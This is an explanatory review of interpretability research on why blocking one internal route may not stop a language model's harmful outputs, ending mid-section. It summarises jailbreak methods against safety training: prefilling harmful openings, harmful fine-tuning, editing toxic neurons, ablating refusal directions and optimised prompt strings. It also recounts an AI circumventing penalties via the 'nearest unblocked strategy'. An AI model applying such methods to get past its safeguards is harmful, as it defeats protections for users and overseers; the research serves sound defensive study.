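# Alternative internal routes to harmful outputs in language models, and why blocking one may not prevent the harm

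## What a route to an output is, and what it means to block one

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Some of the text it can produce is harmful, such as working instructions for a weapon or a script for a fraud. Developers can try to prevent these outputs by training the model to refuse, deleting some of its units, or suppressing the internal activity that accompanies harmful answers. Each method acts on particular computations, but other computations in the same network may lead to the same answer, so blocking one set may not prevent the harmful output.

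How often this happens is disputed. One view is that harmful outputs depend on a shared mechanism, which a developer could block once they found it. The other is that many separate mechanisms can each produce harmful outputs, so blocking them one by one would be slow, with no clear end. Comparing these views requires terms for the parts of a model and for what researchers do to them.

### The parts of a transformer

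The standard design for a language model is the transformer. It turns each input token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer followed by a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer (*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, 2025). Both layers read from a running vector at each token position, called the residual stream, and add their results back to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. The stream does no processing of its own. After the last block, the model converts the stream into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine how likely each token is to come next.

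An attention layer consists of attention heads that work in parallel. Each head moves information between token positions by reading from the residual stream at one position and writing to it at another. An MLP layer consists of neurons and works within a single position. Each neuron responds to some pattern in the stream and adds its own vector, scaled by how strongly it responds. These components communicate across layers and positions only through the residual stream, which *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition.

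Since every component adds to the same sum, it makes sense to ask what each one contributed and by what path. For a model with one attention layer and no MLP layers, Elhage and colleagues rewrote the whole computation as a sum in which each term is one path from input to output. One term runs directly from the input token to the output scores and captures simple word-pair statistics, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Each attention head adds one more term. Full-sized models are harder to separate into paths. Their neurons respond non-linearly, so one path's contribution depends on the others, and researchers have to identify the paths by experiment.

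Two further units of analysis are not physical parts of the network. The first is the direction. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) states the hypothesis behind much of this research, that a concept or behaviour corresponds to a direction in the space of activations (the numbers inside a model during a run). Under this hypothesis, the activation moves along that direction when the concept is present. A single coordinate of the stream is a poor guide to any concept, because a model represents more concepts in the stream than the stream has dimensions.

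The second is the SAE feature. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that researchers train to represent the stream as a combination of a few units from a very large set. In the notation of *CircuitSteer* (2026), the encoder computes z = ReLU(Wh + b), where h is the stream, W and b are learned numbers, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each entry of z is a feature. A decoder then approximately reconstructs h from z. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* is the best-known example. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the company's researchers found a feature that became active at mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they turned it up, the model's replies began to focus on the bridge.

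### What researchers do to a model

Ablation removes a component's contribution, for example by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many texts, to see what depends on it. Researchers can also ablate a direction. If r is a vector of length one along the direction, directional ablation replaces each activation x with x − r(r·x), which removes only the component of x along r. *AbsTopK* (2025) describes doing this at every layer so that the model cannot encode the direction anywhere in its residual stream.

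Steering instead adds a direction v with strength λ, so h becomes h + λv. A clamp holds a chosen SAE feature at a fixed value while the model runs. *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (Cui, Shen and Yang, 2026) uses a version that encodes the stream, fixes the chosen features, decodes the result, and adds back whatever part of the original stream the SAE failed to reconstruct, so the clamp changes only the part that the SAE captures.

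Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. *PatchLens* (2026) explains it with two prompts. The model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter then reruns the Colosseum prompt, replacing the activation at one layer and position with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that activation carried information about which landmark the prompt named.

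Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the direction of copying matters. Copying a component's activations from a run without the behaviour into a run with it tests whether the component is necessary, while copying the other way tests whether it is sufficient, and neither result implies the other.

Refusal training changes a model's weights, the learned numbers that stay fixed from one run to the next. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic method as fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples) on harmful requests paired with refusals. The developer specifies the answer, and the training process finds an internal change that produces it. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three types of refusal training on three models and found that how the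 model computed a refusal depended on the type of training, not only on the data.

### Route, block, handle and bottleneck

A route is a chain of internal computation that can, by itself, take a model from an input to a given output. A chain that only contributes to the output is not a route. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes how Claude adds 36 and 59. One strand of computation estimates that the sum is around 92, while another uses the final digits to determine that it ends in 5. Neither strand gives 95 alone, so the two together form one route, and losing either would probably damage the answer.

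Two routes to an output are alternatives when each can produce it without the other. They may still share parts, and how much they can share and still count as two is partly a matter of convention. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) measures this overlap for circuits, the subsets of a model's components and connections that perform some task. It divides the number of connections that two circuits share by the number that appear in at least one of them. A value near zero means the circuits are almost separate mechanisms.

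A block is any intervention meant to stop a route from producing its output, whether by training, editing weights or changing activations. It only needs to break one link in the chain.

A causal handle is a component that changes a behaviour when manipulated, whether or not the behaviour has other routes. A bottleneck is a component that every route to the behaviour passes through, so blocking it ends the behaviour. Most experiments on model internals establish that a component is a handle, and much of the trouble in this field comes from mistaking handles for bottlenecks. Cui and colleagues make the same distinction for sets of SAE features and propose a strict test for bottlenecks. A set passes only if no permitted change to the residual stream can restore the behaviour while the features are clamped.

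The entire residual stream is a trivial bottleneck, as Mueller (2024) observes in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, because all information collapses into it at the end of each layer. Setting the stream to zero at every position would prevent any harmful answer, but it would also prevent any useful one. A bottleneck helps a developer only if it is narrow enough to block without badly damaging the rest of the model, and Mueller sees no reason in advance to expect one at the level of neurons, attention heads or SAE features.

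### Two units and a threshold

Suppose that a model's output is harmful whenever a certain internal score exceeds 1, and that on some prompt two units feed this score. Unit A contributes 1.5 and unit B contributes 1.2. An experimenter who ablates them singly and then together finds this:

| Units removed | Score | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 | Harmful |
| A | 1.2 | Harmful |
| B | 1.5 | Harmful |
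| A and B | 0 | Harmless |

Suppose two units, A and B, are together the whole cause of an output, but removing either one alone leaves the output unchanged. Someone who tests one unit at a time and watches only the output will wrongly conclude that neither matters.

Philosophers call this situation overdetermination. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) gives the standard usage, in which the term refers to causes that contribute to an effect but are not necessary for it. Such causes fail the "but-for" test, which an event passes only if the effect would not have occurred without it. Mueller illustrates this with two children who throw rocks at the same bottle at the same moment. The bottle would have broken if only one of them had thrown, yet it would be odd to say that neither rock broke it. He objects that interpretability researchers usually ablate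 components one by one, which applies the but-for test and so systematically misses redundant causes.

Running the test in reverse finds both units. On a harmless prompt where A and B are both at zero, patching in A's activation from the harmful run raises the score to 1.5 and makes the output harmful. Patching in B's activation alone raises the score to 1.2, which also makes the output harmful. Either unit is sufficient, so neither is necessary, as in a logical OR gate.

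In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) combined the two kinds of patching to look for such gates in GPT-2 small, an early and very small OpenAI model. One task was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Removing just one connection in an OR gate barely changed the model's output. The inputs to an OR gate almost always came from components that performed the same function, which suggests that these components were spare copies more than different methods.

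In the example, removing A cuts the score from 2.7 to 1.2 but leaves the output unchanged, so an experimenter who could measure the score would see that A matters. Mueller concedes that in real networks causes usually add up, each with a measurable share, and in 2024 he knew of no demonstration in a large language model of components so redundant that removing one had no measurable effect. This offers only limited reassurance about safety, because contributions that add up in the score can still be redundant in the output. The output depends on whether the score passes a threshold, since the model either writes the instructions or does not.

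Now suppose there is a unit U upstream that is the only input to both A and B. When U is active, they contribute 1.5 and 1.2 as before, and when U is at zero, they contribute nothing. Removing U therefore takes the score from 2.7 to 0. U is a bottleneck, and a developer who found it could block the harmful output without knowing that A and B exist. But if another unit also drove B strongly enough to keep its contribution at 1.1 without U, removing U would leave a score of 1.1, and the output would still be harmful. Whether a component is a bottleneck depends on the rest of the network, so one successful ablation cannot establish that it is one.

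A bottleneck can also lie downstream of redundant parts. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) describes a small network whose training forces it to learn a copying task twice, once in each of two attention blocks. Either block alone is enough, but the network has no substitute for the final step that turns their results into an output.

### Why a blocked output can persist

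The argument that blocking one route may fail to prevent the harm has three premises.

1. The model has several routes that each suffice for the harmful output.
2. The block covers only some of them.
3. Something leads the model onto a route that the block does not cover.

If all three premises hold, the harmful output returns by another route, which is rerouting. The first premise fails if the apparent routes all pass through a bottleneck, and the second fails if the block covers every route. The third, which is easy to overlook, fails if a route exists in the weights but no realistic input or later change to the model brings it into use.

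The evidence on the first premise is mixed. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* proves that a task can have two circuits that overlap little and each preserve the model's accuracy. However, the proof assumes that the model already contains two sets of connections with nearly equal contributions, so it doesn't establish how common such redundancy is. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports measurements on trained models from three families. The researchers chose questions that require combining two facts, took the group of neurons that a normal analysis would identify as responsible, and tested every subset of it. Alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer, but less so when it was confident.

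*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a negative result. Its experiments located a circuit for animacy (whether a word denotes a living thing) in each of four models, deleted it, and repeated the search on what remained. The second search found almost nothing that could do the same job. This is evidence against a compact spare circuit for animacy, though this kind of search could have missed a diffuse one. None of these studies concerned harmful outputs, so they bear on the premise only by analogy.

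The third premise has at least four possible causes, which need different remedies. The simplest is that the other route was already active. In the table, B was contributing 1.2 all along, so "rerouting" slightly overstates the change, since the output never went away. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a harmless example from models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Several parallel pathways write the answer into the residual stream at the same time, each drawing on a different part of the text, such as the question or the reasoning so far.

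In the examples for the other three causes, B ordinarily contributes only 0.6. Removing A now lowers the score to 0.6, and the output is harmless. The output can become harmful again if later components compensate in the same run, with B rising from 0.6 to 1.2 in response to the loss of A. Researchers call this self-repair. Further training can also bring the harm back by changing the weights until B ordinarily contributes 1.2. Training makes whatever changes reduce its error measure, and these need not include restoring A.

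The last candidate is a different input. A reworded request might activate a third unit, C, which adds 1.3 and was inactive on the prompts the developer tested. There is good evidence from harmless tasks that rewording can have this effect. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested whether circuits found on one variant of a task also worked on another variant. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, and in only one direction for 86. In the remaining 7 pairs, neither circuit accounted for the model's behaviour on the other's variant. These 7 are the stronger evidence for separate mechanisms, because a one-way transfer can mean that one mechanism includes the other.

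A block can also fail without an alternative route. It may be too weak, as when a clamp lowers A from 1.5 to 1.1 and A alone still keeps the score above the threshold. Or an input may disable the block, so that the model produces the harmful output by the original route. Both failures look like rerouting if we examine only the output, because the harmful text appears despite the block. Distinguishing them from rerouting requires checking whether the blocked component stayed blocked.

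### Nearest unblocked strategy

This idea sounds much like an older one in AI safety, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, called the "nearest unblocked strategy". If an agent judges action X to be best and its programmers add a penalty that they believe excludes X, the agent's new best action is likely to be the one most similar to X that does not trigger the penalty. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* gives the full account.

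In the worked example, an AI with the goal of making people happy considers giving them heroin. When the programmers penalise heroin, it considers cocaine instead. When they penalise every drug on the prohibited list, it considers inventing a new one. When they forbid it to administer drugs by force, it plans to have an outside machine or paid humans do so. Each patch works until the system becomes capable enough to think of options that the patch does not cover.

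Arbital lists three conditions under which the pattern should recur. The system must choose actions by their consequences, or run another kind of search that can land on a near neighbour of a blocked option. The domain must be too rich for anyone to list all the neighbours, as one could in noughts and crosses. And the designers must lack an exact specification of what they value. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied beneath the article that he did not expect the problem to arise as described. A design that maximises a goal and patches the bad results with ad hoc penalties seemed "totally doomed" to him for broader reasons, and he thought reasonable people would not build it. Yudkowsky suspected that they really disagreed about whether advanced agents would end up maximising something over a rich space of options.

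Internal rerouting can happen whichever side of that disagreement is right. The two-unit network has no goal, considers no options and registers no prohibition. It still produces its output without A because 1.2 is greater than 1. Another difference is that Yudkowsky's agent ends up doing something new, cocaine in place of heroin, whereas a rerouted model gives the same harmful output through a different computation. The two ideas are most similar when there is a search for a way around the block, either through further training or by a person trying different wordings. But the training algorithm or the person does the searching, and it can succeed without the model having a goal.

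## What refusal training changes and what it leaves in place

In the earlier example of two units that feed a harmful score, a developer could stop unit A from contributing by erasing the weights through which it adds to the score, or by altering the layers before it so that it no longer receives the input that activates it. Both methods give the same result on the prompts the developer tests. But if only the input has changed, A can still add to the score, and anything that restores the input restores A's contribution.

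Erasing the weights removes some of the model's ability to produce the output, whereas cutting off their input blocks the output but leaves the ability in place. A model must relearn an ability it has lost, but a small intervention may be enough to restore a blocked output. Experiments have mostly found that safety training blocks outputs without removing the ability to produce them, though some of these experiments establish less than claimed.

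### How preference training lowers toxicity

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) examined how direct preference optimization (DPO) changed the inside of GPT-2 medium, a 24-layer model. DPO trains on pairs of continuations of the same prompt, raising the probability of the preferred one and lowering that of the other. It measures both probabilities relative to the original model's, which keeps the new model from changing too much. Each of the 24,576 training pairs contained an ordinary continuation, which was preferred, and a toxic one full of insults or obscenities.

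In the paper's notation, an MLP neuron adds m·v to the residual stream x, where v is the neuron's value vector and m is its activation. The activation is m = σ(x·k), where k is the neuron's key vector and σ is a non-linear function. To find the neurons that promote toxic words, the researchers trained a probe (a small classifier that detects a property in a model's activations) on about 560,000 labelled comments, then looked for value vectors that point the same way as the probe. Many of these vectors promoted swear words and insults. Subtracting one of them from the last layer lowered the average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.305, which shows that the vector causally affects toxicity.

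DPO lowered the score further, to 0.208. One might guess that it did so by weakening the toxic value vectors, but they hardly moved. Every set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original, where 1 means exactly the same direction. The toxic neurons had become less active instead, and Lee and colleagues traced the cause back through the network:

1. Training made tiny changes to the value vectors of many neurons in earlier layers.
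2. Most of those neurons are inactive on the provocative prompts, but GPT-2's activation function gives an inactive neuron a small negative value, not zero. Each neuron therefore adds its change to the stream with the sign reversed.
3. These small additions together shift the residual stream in a consistent direction.
4. The shifted stream matches the toxic neurons' keys less well, so these neurons write less into it.

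The researchers then reversed the training's effect by multiplying the key vectors of just seven toxic neurons by ten. The toxicity score rose from 0.208 to 0.458, close to its level before training, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as it had before the edit. The model had therefore kept the ability to produce toxic text, and a very small change was enough to bring it out. It is less clear that the toxicity came back by its original route. The edit shows that these seven neurons are sufficient when amplified, but they may now be producing an effect that many other neurons used to contribute to.

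### How much of the reduction the toxic neurons explain

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested how much of DPO's effect comes from changes to the toxic neurons. They trained GPT-2 medium and three larger models with DPO, then set chosen neurons in each original model to their average activations after DPO. If DPO reduced toxicity only by quieting the toxic neurons, patching those neurons this way would reproduce the full reduction.

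The 256 neurons that best matched the toxicity probe accounted for only 24% of the reduction in GPT-2 medium, 16.5% in Mistral-7B and about 3% or less in the other two models. A stricter selection, of neurons whose value vectors promote recognisably toxic words, accounted for less than 2% in each of the three larger models.

The researchers then took the neurons whose contribution to toxicity had fallen and sorted them into four groups by whether the value vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether the neuron's activation was positive or negative before DPO. They patched one group at a time, leaving the earlier patches in place. The table shows the share of DPO's toxicity reduction reached after each step, calculated from the study's toxicity scores.

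| Neurons patched | GPT-2 medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, positive activation | 41% | 3% | 7% | 2% |
| Plus anti-toxic, negative activation | 98% | 12% | 62% | 63% |
| Plus toxic, negative activation | 105% | 41% | 74% | 85% |
| Plus anti-toxic, positive activation | 121% | 85% | 94% | 117% |

The difference between two rows depends on the order of patching and on interactions between neurons, so it does not measure one group's own share. In Mistral-7B, patching the roughly 70,000 neurons of the first group reduced toxicity less than patching the 256 most toxic ones. Some totals exceed 100% because the patch leaves out the other neurons, whose contribution to toxicity rose during DPO and offset part of the reduction.

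The success of the four groups together is not very surprising, since they make up about half of all the MLP neurons and the researchers picked them because their contributions had fallen. The failure of the small sets is more informative. It shows that in the larger models, DPO works mainly through slight changes almost everywhere that add up, rather than by quietening a few neurons that write toxic words. In Llama-3.1-8B, an edit that changed 55% of the neurons by 1% each matched DPO's toxicity score, though it somewhat reduced how closely the model's text overlapped with real Wikipedia text.

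Both studies found that DPO barely changes the weights and leaves the toxic value vectors in place. Yang and colleagues suggest that DPO may only thinly mask the harmful capability, so that small disruptions anywhere in the model could expose it. Their patching experiments don't show what deleting the toxic neurons would do, because setting a neuron to its activation after DPO is usually a much smaller change than deleting it. They also rely on a single direction for toxicity. When Yang and colleagues tried three directions in GPT-2 medium, most value vectors pointed towards toxicity on one and away from it on another, which made the grouping hard to apply.

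Toxicity is also easier to prevent than most harms, because a model can avoid an obscenity by choosing another word, whereas refusing to explain how to make a weapon requires it to withhold a long and accurate text.

### Refusal in the first words of a reply

The best-known account of refusal training, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), claims that safety training mainly changes the model's first few output tokens. A language model's probability of giving a harmful answer is the probability of the first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. Training can bring this product to zero by making the first token impossible, even if the model would certainly write the rest once it had begun.

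"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" tests whether a refusal opening is enough to make a model without safety training look safe. The base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, which had no such training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% and 85.4% of 330 harmful requests. When the researchers started each reply with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. The base models had already learned from ordinary text how to continue a refusal, so safety training only had to make them start one to look safe.

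In the second test, the researchers looked for this shortcut in the trained models. They took harmful answers to the same requests and, at each token, compared the predictions of a safety-trained model with those of its base version. They measured the difference with the KL divergence, the sum of p·log(p/q) over all possible next tokens, where p and q are the two models' probabilities. It is zero when the predictions are the same. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later in the answer.

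This suggests that anyone who can get past the opening can still get the harmful continuation. Llama-2-7B-Chat almost never answered the harmful requests normally, but when researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it went on to produce harmful text for 42.1% of the requests. With 40 tokens, the rate was 57.0%. This is stronger evidence about whether training prevents the harm than the divergence curve, because the model actually wrote the harmful text.

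In one experiment, researchers trained the model on artificial replies that begin with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. When an attacker supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the success rate fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. On the same set of requests, the success rate of an attack that searches for a string to add to the prompt fell by only about half, from 36.5% to 18.4%. The first tokens of the reply therefore explain some of the model's weakness to that second attack, but probably not all of it.

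The other experiment tested whether limiting changes to the start of a response would preserve refusal during later training. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88.9%. When training strongly penalized changes to the first five tokens of the response, and penalized changes to later tokens much more weakly, the rate rose only to 4.6%.

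Qi and colleagues suggest that the problem comes partly from the training data. People rarely write examples in which someone starts to explain a crime and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal never produces a harmful beginning for training to penalise.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical explanation in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. Once a refusal has begun, the base model already predicts its later tokens confidently, so training on them changes the model little. If the model gives the next token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its prediction (the signal that drives changes to the weights) is smaller than C√(2ε), where C is a constant. On Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the measured probabilities rose sharply after the opening, but only to values of around 0.5, which the paper argues is high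 for open-ended text. At 0.5 the bound is simply C, so it no longer shows that later tokens have less effect on training. The explanation may still be right, but the theorem proves it only for much more predictable text.

Lyu and colleagues also found that inserting a short harmful phrase well into a refusal could turn the reply harmful. They explain this by a model's tendency to continue whatever it has just written, at any point in the reply. On this account, the opening is only the earliest place where that tendency can work for or against safety.

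### How the claim has held up

The same pattern appears in models that do not write from left to right. Diffusion language models start with blank positions and fill them in over many steps, in various orders. *A2D* (2025) repeated the divergence test on two such models, LLaDA-Instruct and LLaDA-1.5, with 150 harmful prompts. In every order tested, safety training had changed the earliest steps most, and the difference soon faded. Safety training therefore seems to have its largest effect on the tokens a model generates first, wherever they are in the text.

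The model can still refuse after the opening, though. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes inserting the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of a harmful answer. This restored refusal even after a jailbreak (an input that makes a safety-trained model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse) had drawn out harmful text. Activations at the inserted marker cleanly separated harmful from harmless content, and the separation grew stronger as the answer went on. The generated tokens carried much less of this signal. So deep into a reply, the model can still be capable of both continuing the harmful answer and refusing, and the tokens just before that point help determine which it does.

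Models that write out their reasoning before they answer have a different weakness. *First Token Matters* (2026) tracked how strongly their activations point in a refusal direction and linked a drop around the first generated token to unsafe answers. In R1-8B, one of the models tested, there was also a noticeable drop on harmless requests, while R1-7B stayed fairly steady on them. Part of the drop may therefore reflect the start of reasoning rather than a loss of safety.

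*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes the concentration of changes in early tokens to training on sequences as such, whatever the method, because early tokens influence every later prediction and so receive stronger training signals. *SAVeR²* (2026) provides evidence against a strong version of that view, in which no training could avoid the concentration. It trains models to reason about safety before they answer, and their divergence from the base model stayed high throughout the output on safety prompts but low on general prompts. Training can therefore change predictions for later tokens, though this does not by itself prove that forcing a harmful opening would fail to produce a harmful output.

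*ShallowDefend* (2026) still calls current models shallow but makes use of that weakness. Its model writes a short assessment of the request, then a decision token that controls the rest of the reply. The two models diverge throughout the assessment, most strongly near the decision, and then converge. *ShallowDefend* presents this as removing a single point of attack, but the convergence means that much still depends on the decision being right.

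In the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, the training method also affected how the difference between harmful and harmless prompts developed across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. The difference built up gradually after training on reasoning but peaked in the middle layers after the other two methods. A refusal that is spread across layers can still be concentrated at certain positions in the reply, and vice versa. The more gradual build-up did not give the best protection. On one set of attacks against Llama-3.1-8B, 6.7% succeeded after training on reasoning, compared with 1.2% after preference training without reasoning.

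The claim has therefore held up for much ordinary refusal training. It is weaker as a general rule, because training designed to spread the change further can do so.

### Concepts that stay readable

A model can also withhold something because the prompt tells it to, with no change to its weights. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, studied what happens inside a model that obeys such an instruction. The effect is named after a psychology experiment in which people struggled not to think of a white bear.

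The researchers used 17 concepts, including weapons, fraud and self-harm, with 136 everyday contexts such as "Describe an arctic environment." For each context, they wrote prompts that left the concept out, asked for it, forbade it by name, forbade it by description, or forbade something unrelated. They then used probes to measure how strongly each concept showed in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. At the tokens most closely tied to the concept, the average probe score in layer 4 was 0.07 when the concept was left out, 0.87 when it was requested and 0.88 when it was forbidden. The researchers dropped any output that broke the ban, so the 0.88 comes only from cases in which the model obeyed.

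High scores are unsurprising, because a prompt that forbids white bears contains the words "white bear". Bans that only describe the concept partly avoid this problem. Averaged over layers, the score was 0.14 without the concept, 0.55 with a ban that only described it and 0.77 with a direct mention, and Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B-IT gave the same ordering. But a description such as "a large white mammal living in arctic regions" still identifies the animal. None of the five conditions gives the description without forbidding anything, so the results don't show how much of the 0.55 comes from the description alone. At the last token of the prompt, where the reply begins, the effect of a ban was strongest in layer 3 and faded in deeper layers.

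Ramnauth and Scassellati also claim that forbidden concepts leak into the text. Replies written under a ban were slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than replies to prompts that left it out, by 0.012 on their similarity scale. But replies written under a ban on something unrelated were closer still, by another 0.0115. The comparison is a little uneven because the researchers kept replies that named the concept under the unrelated ban. Even so, it gives little reason to think that forbidding a concept causes it to leak. Their zero rate of explicit mentions under a ban is also weak evidence of obedience, since they had removed the replies that mentioned the concept.

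### From a readable concept to a usable route

Finding that a concept is still represented in a model does not show that the model could still produce the harm. A model has to recognise a request for a bomb in order to refuse it, so we should expect to find "bomb" in the activations of even a perfectly safe model. A probe can also detect information that nothing later in the network uses. Ramnauth and Scassellati accept that their evidence is correlational and call for experiments that intervene on the representations. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, are similarly cautious about the wider idea that safety training changes what models output without fully changing their representations. They treat it as a hypothesis to check for each model and intervention, not a settled explanation.

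One useful experiment would strengthen the forbidden concept's representation while the ban stayed in place and see whether the forbidden content appeared. Because a large enough disturbance might break any instruction, the experiment would also need to show that an equally strong push along an unrelated direction does not produce the content. A second experiment would remove the representation. If the model then started to break the ban, the representation was probably helping to enforce it. If the model could no longer produce the content even when asked, the representation was probably needed to produce it. Both could be true, since the model may use the same representation to recognize the content and to produce it.

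Answers rated as harmful also need to be checked for accuracy. Qi and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge harmfulness, and such a judge may rate fluent instructions as harmful even if they would not work. A model trained without the dangerous material would make a good comparison, since it might still recognise the topic and give plausible but wrong answers.

By these standards, the experiment with supplied openings gives good evidence of a usable route to harmful text, and the edit to seven neurons gives good evidence of one to toxic language. The white bear experiment shows only that the model represents what it must avoid. Even a usable route may be hard for an ordinary user to reach, because editing neurons requires access to the weights and supplying an opening requires control over the start of the reply.

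## How many mechanisms carry refusal, and whether jailbreaks disable the same one

If a model can still write harmful text after training, its safety depends on whatever makes it refuse. Like any other output, refusal can have several internal routes or depend on a single bottleneck. Here a bottleneck is a weakness, because anyone who disables it gets the harmful answer. A model with independent routes to refusal would still refuse after losing one of them.

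### The refusal direction

The case for a single mechanism began with Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, who reported in 2024 that one direction in the residual stream controls whether a model refuses. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, set out how to compute it. Researchers run the model on harmful prompts that it refuses and on harmless prompts that it answers. They record the activation h at one layer and token position, then subtract one average from the other:

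r = (average h over harmful prompts) − (average h over harmless prompts)

This is the difference-in-means direction. To remove it, they use directional ablation, which for a vector of any length is:

h′ = h − (h·r / |r|²) r

For example, suppose activations had only two coordinates, and harmful prompts averaged (3, 1) while harmless ones averaged (1, 1). Then r would be (2, 0), and removing the component along r from the activation (3, 4) would leave (0, 4). The second coordinate, which had the same average for both sets of prompts, would not change.

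If the direction r controls refusal, adding it on harmless prompts should make the model refuse them, and removing it at every layer and position on harmful prompts should make the model comply. Researchers compute r at many layers and positions and keep the version with the strongest effect in these tests.

If a direction passes both tests, we can change refusal by intervening on it, but we learn little from this about how many mechanisms are involved. The formula captures every average difference between the two sets of prompts, including any unrelated to refusal. Many attention heads and neurons could also write to the residual stream along r, in which case removing it would disable many mechanisms at once.

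### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They started with a random vector and adjusted it towards three goals: removing it should make the model answer harmful requests, adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones, and removing it should leave the model's responses to harmless requests unchanged.

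The optimised directions disabled refusal about as well as the difference-in-means direction and did less damage elsewhere. Gemma 2 9B normally scored 61.1 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Removing the difference-in-means direction lowered its score to 52.8, while removing the optimised direction lowered it to 56.7. The difference-in-means direction therefore seems to contain something besides refusal.

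The researchers then looked for whole regions of such directions. A refusal cone with N dimensions contains every vector of the form

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N

where the b's are vectors of length one at right angles to each other, no λ is negative, and at least one is above zero. The rule against negative values keeps every vector in the cone pointing towards refusal. To test a cone, they sampled 256 vectors from it and measured how often the model answered harmful requests when they removed each one. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. As the number of dimensions rose, the weakest vectors in the cone became less effective, and this happened sooner in the smaller Qwen models.

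A five-dimensional cone contains infinitely many refusal directions, but removing any one of them is often enough to get past refusal. A model with a spare route to refusal would go on refusing after losing one direction, so the cone is not evidence of five backup routes.

Removing any one of several directions can stop a model from refusing, and adding any one can make it refuse. Suppose a model refuses when a score exceeds 1, and directions A and B each contribute 0.7 on harmful prompts. Removing either lowers the score from 1.4 to 0.7, so the model complies. Adding 1.4 units of either on a harmless prompt, twice its normal contribution, makes the model refuse. At its normal level, neither direction is strong enough to cause a refusal without the other.

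### Why orthogonal directions can affect each other

The b's that define a cone are orthogonal, meaning at right angles, and it is tempting to treat orthogonal directions as separate mechanisms. If r and v are orthogonal and v has length one, removing v from an activation x does not change how far x extends along r:

r·(x − v(v·x)) = r·x

This guarantee covers only the layer where the direction is removed. If a later neuron responds to v and writes along r, removing v before that neuron will weaken r after it. Wollschläger and colleagues checked for this by finding a refusal direction orthogonal to the difference-in-means direction and removing each in turn on 128 harmful prompts. Removing either one weakened the other in later layers.

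They therefore proposed a stricter standard, which they call representational independence. Two directions λ and μ meet it if, at every layer under study,

cos(x, λ) = cos(x without μ, λ) and cos(x, μ) = cos(x without λ, μ)

Here cos is cosine similarity, which is 0 for orthogonal vectors. "x without μ" is the activation at that layer after removing μ from it and all earlier layers. Removing one direction must not change how strongly the other appears anywhere in the network, even through non-linear effects.

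The search for such directions penalises changes at the last token of the prompt, so it finds pairs that nearly meet the standard at that position. It found several directions that were nearly independent of the difference in means and of one another. Each new one disabled refusal less often than the last, but still more often than a random vector. In Gemma 2 2B, each additional direction removed led to more harmful answers, and removing four or more together led to more than removing the difference in means. Removing difference-in-means directions from several layers did not produce a similar increase.

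This is good evidence that refusal has separable parts, since the gains are what we would expect if the effects of the parts added up. An attacker who controls only the prompt can also target these parts. When the researchers optimised strings of text to suppress one of the independent directions, the model gave harmful answers 36% of the time, about as often as when they removed the direction itself.

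It is less certain how distinct the parts are. The researchers searched for every direction using the same target replies, which they had produced by manipulating the difference-in-means direction. They acknowledge that sharing targets may have kept the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

### Refusals for different reasons

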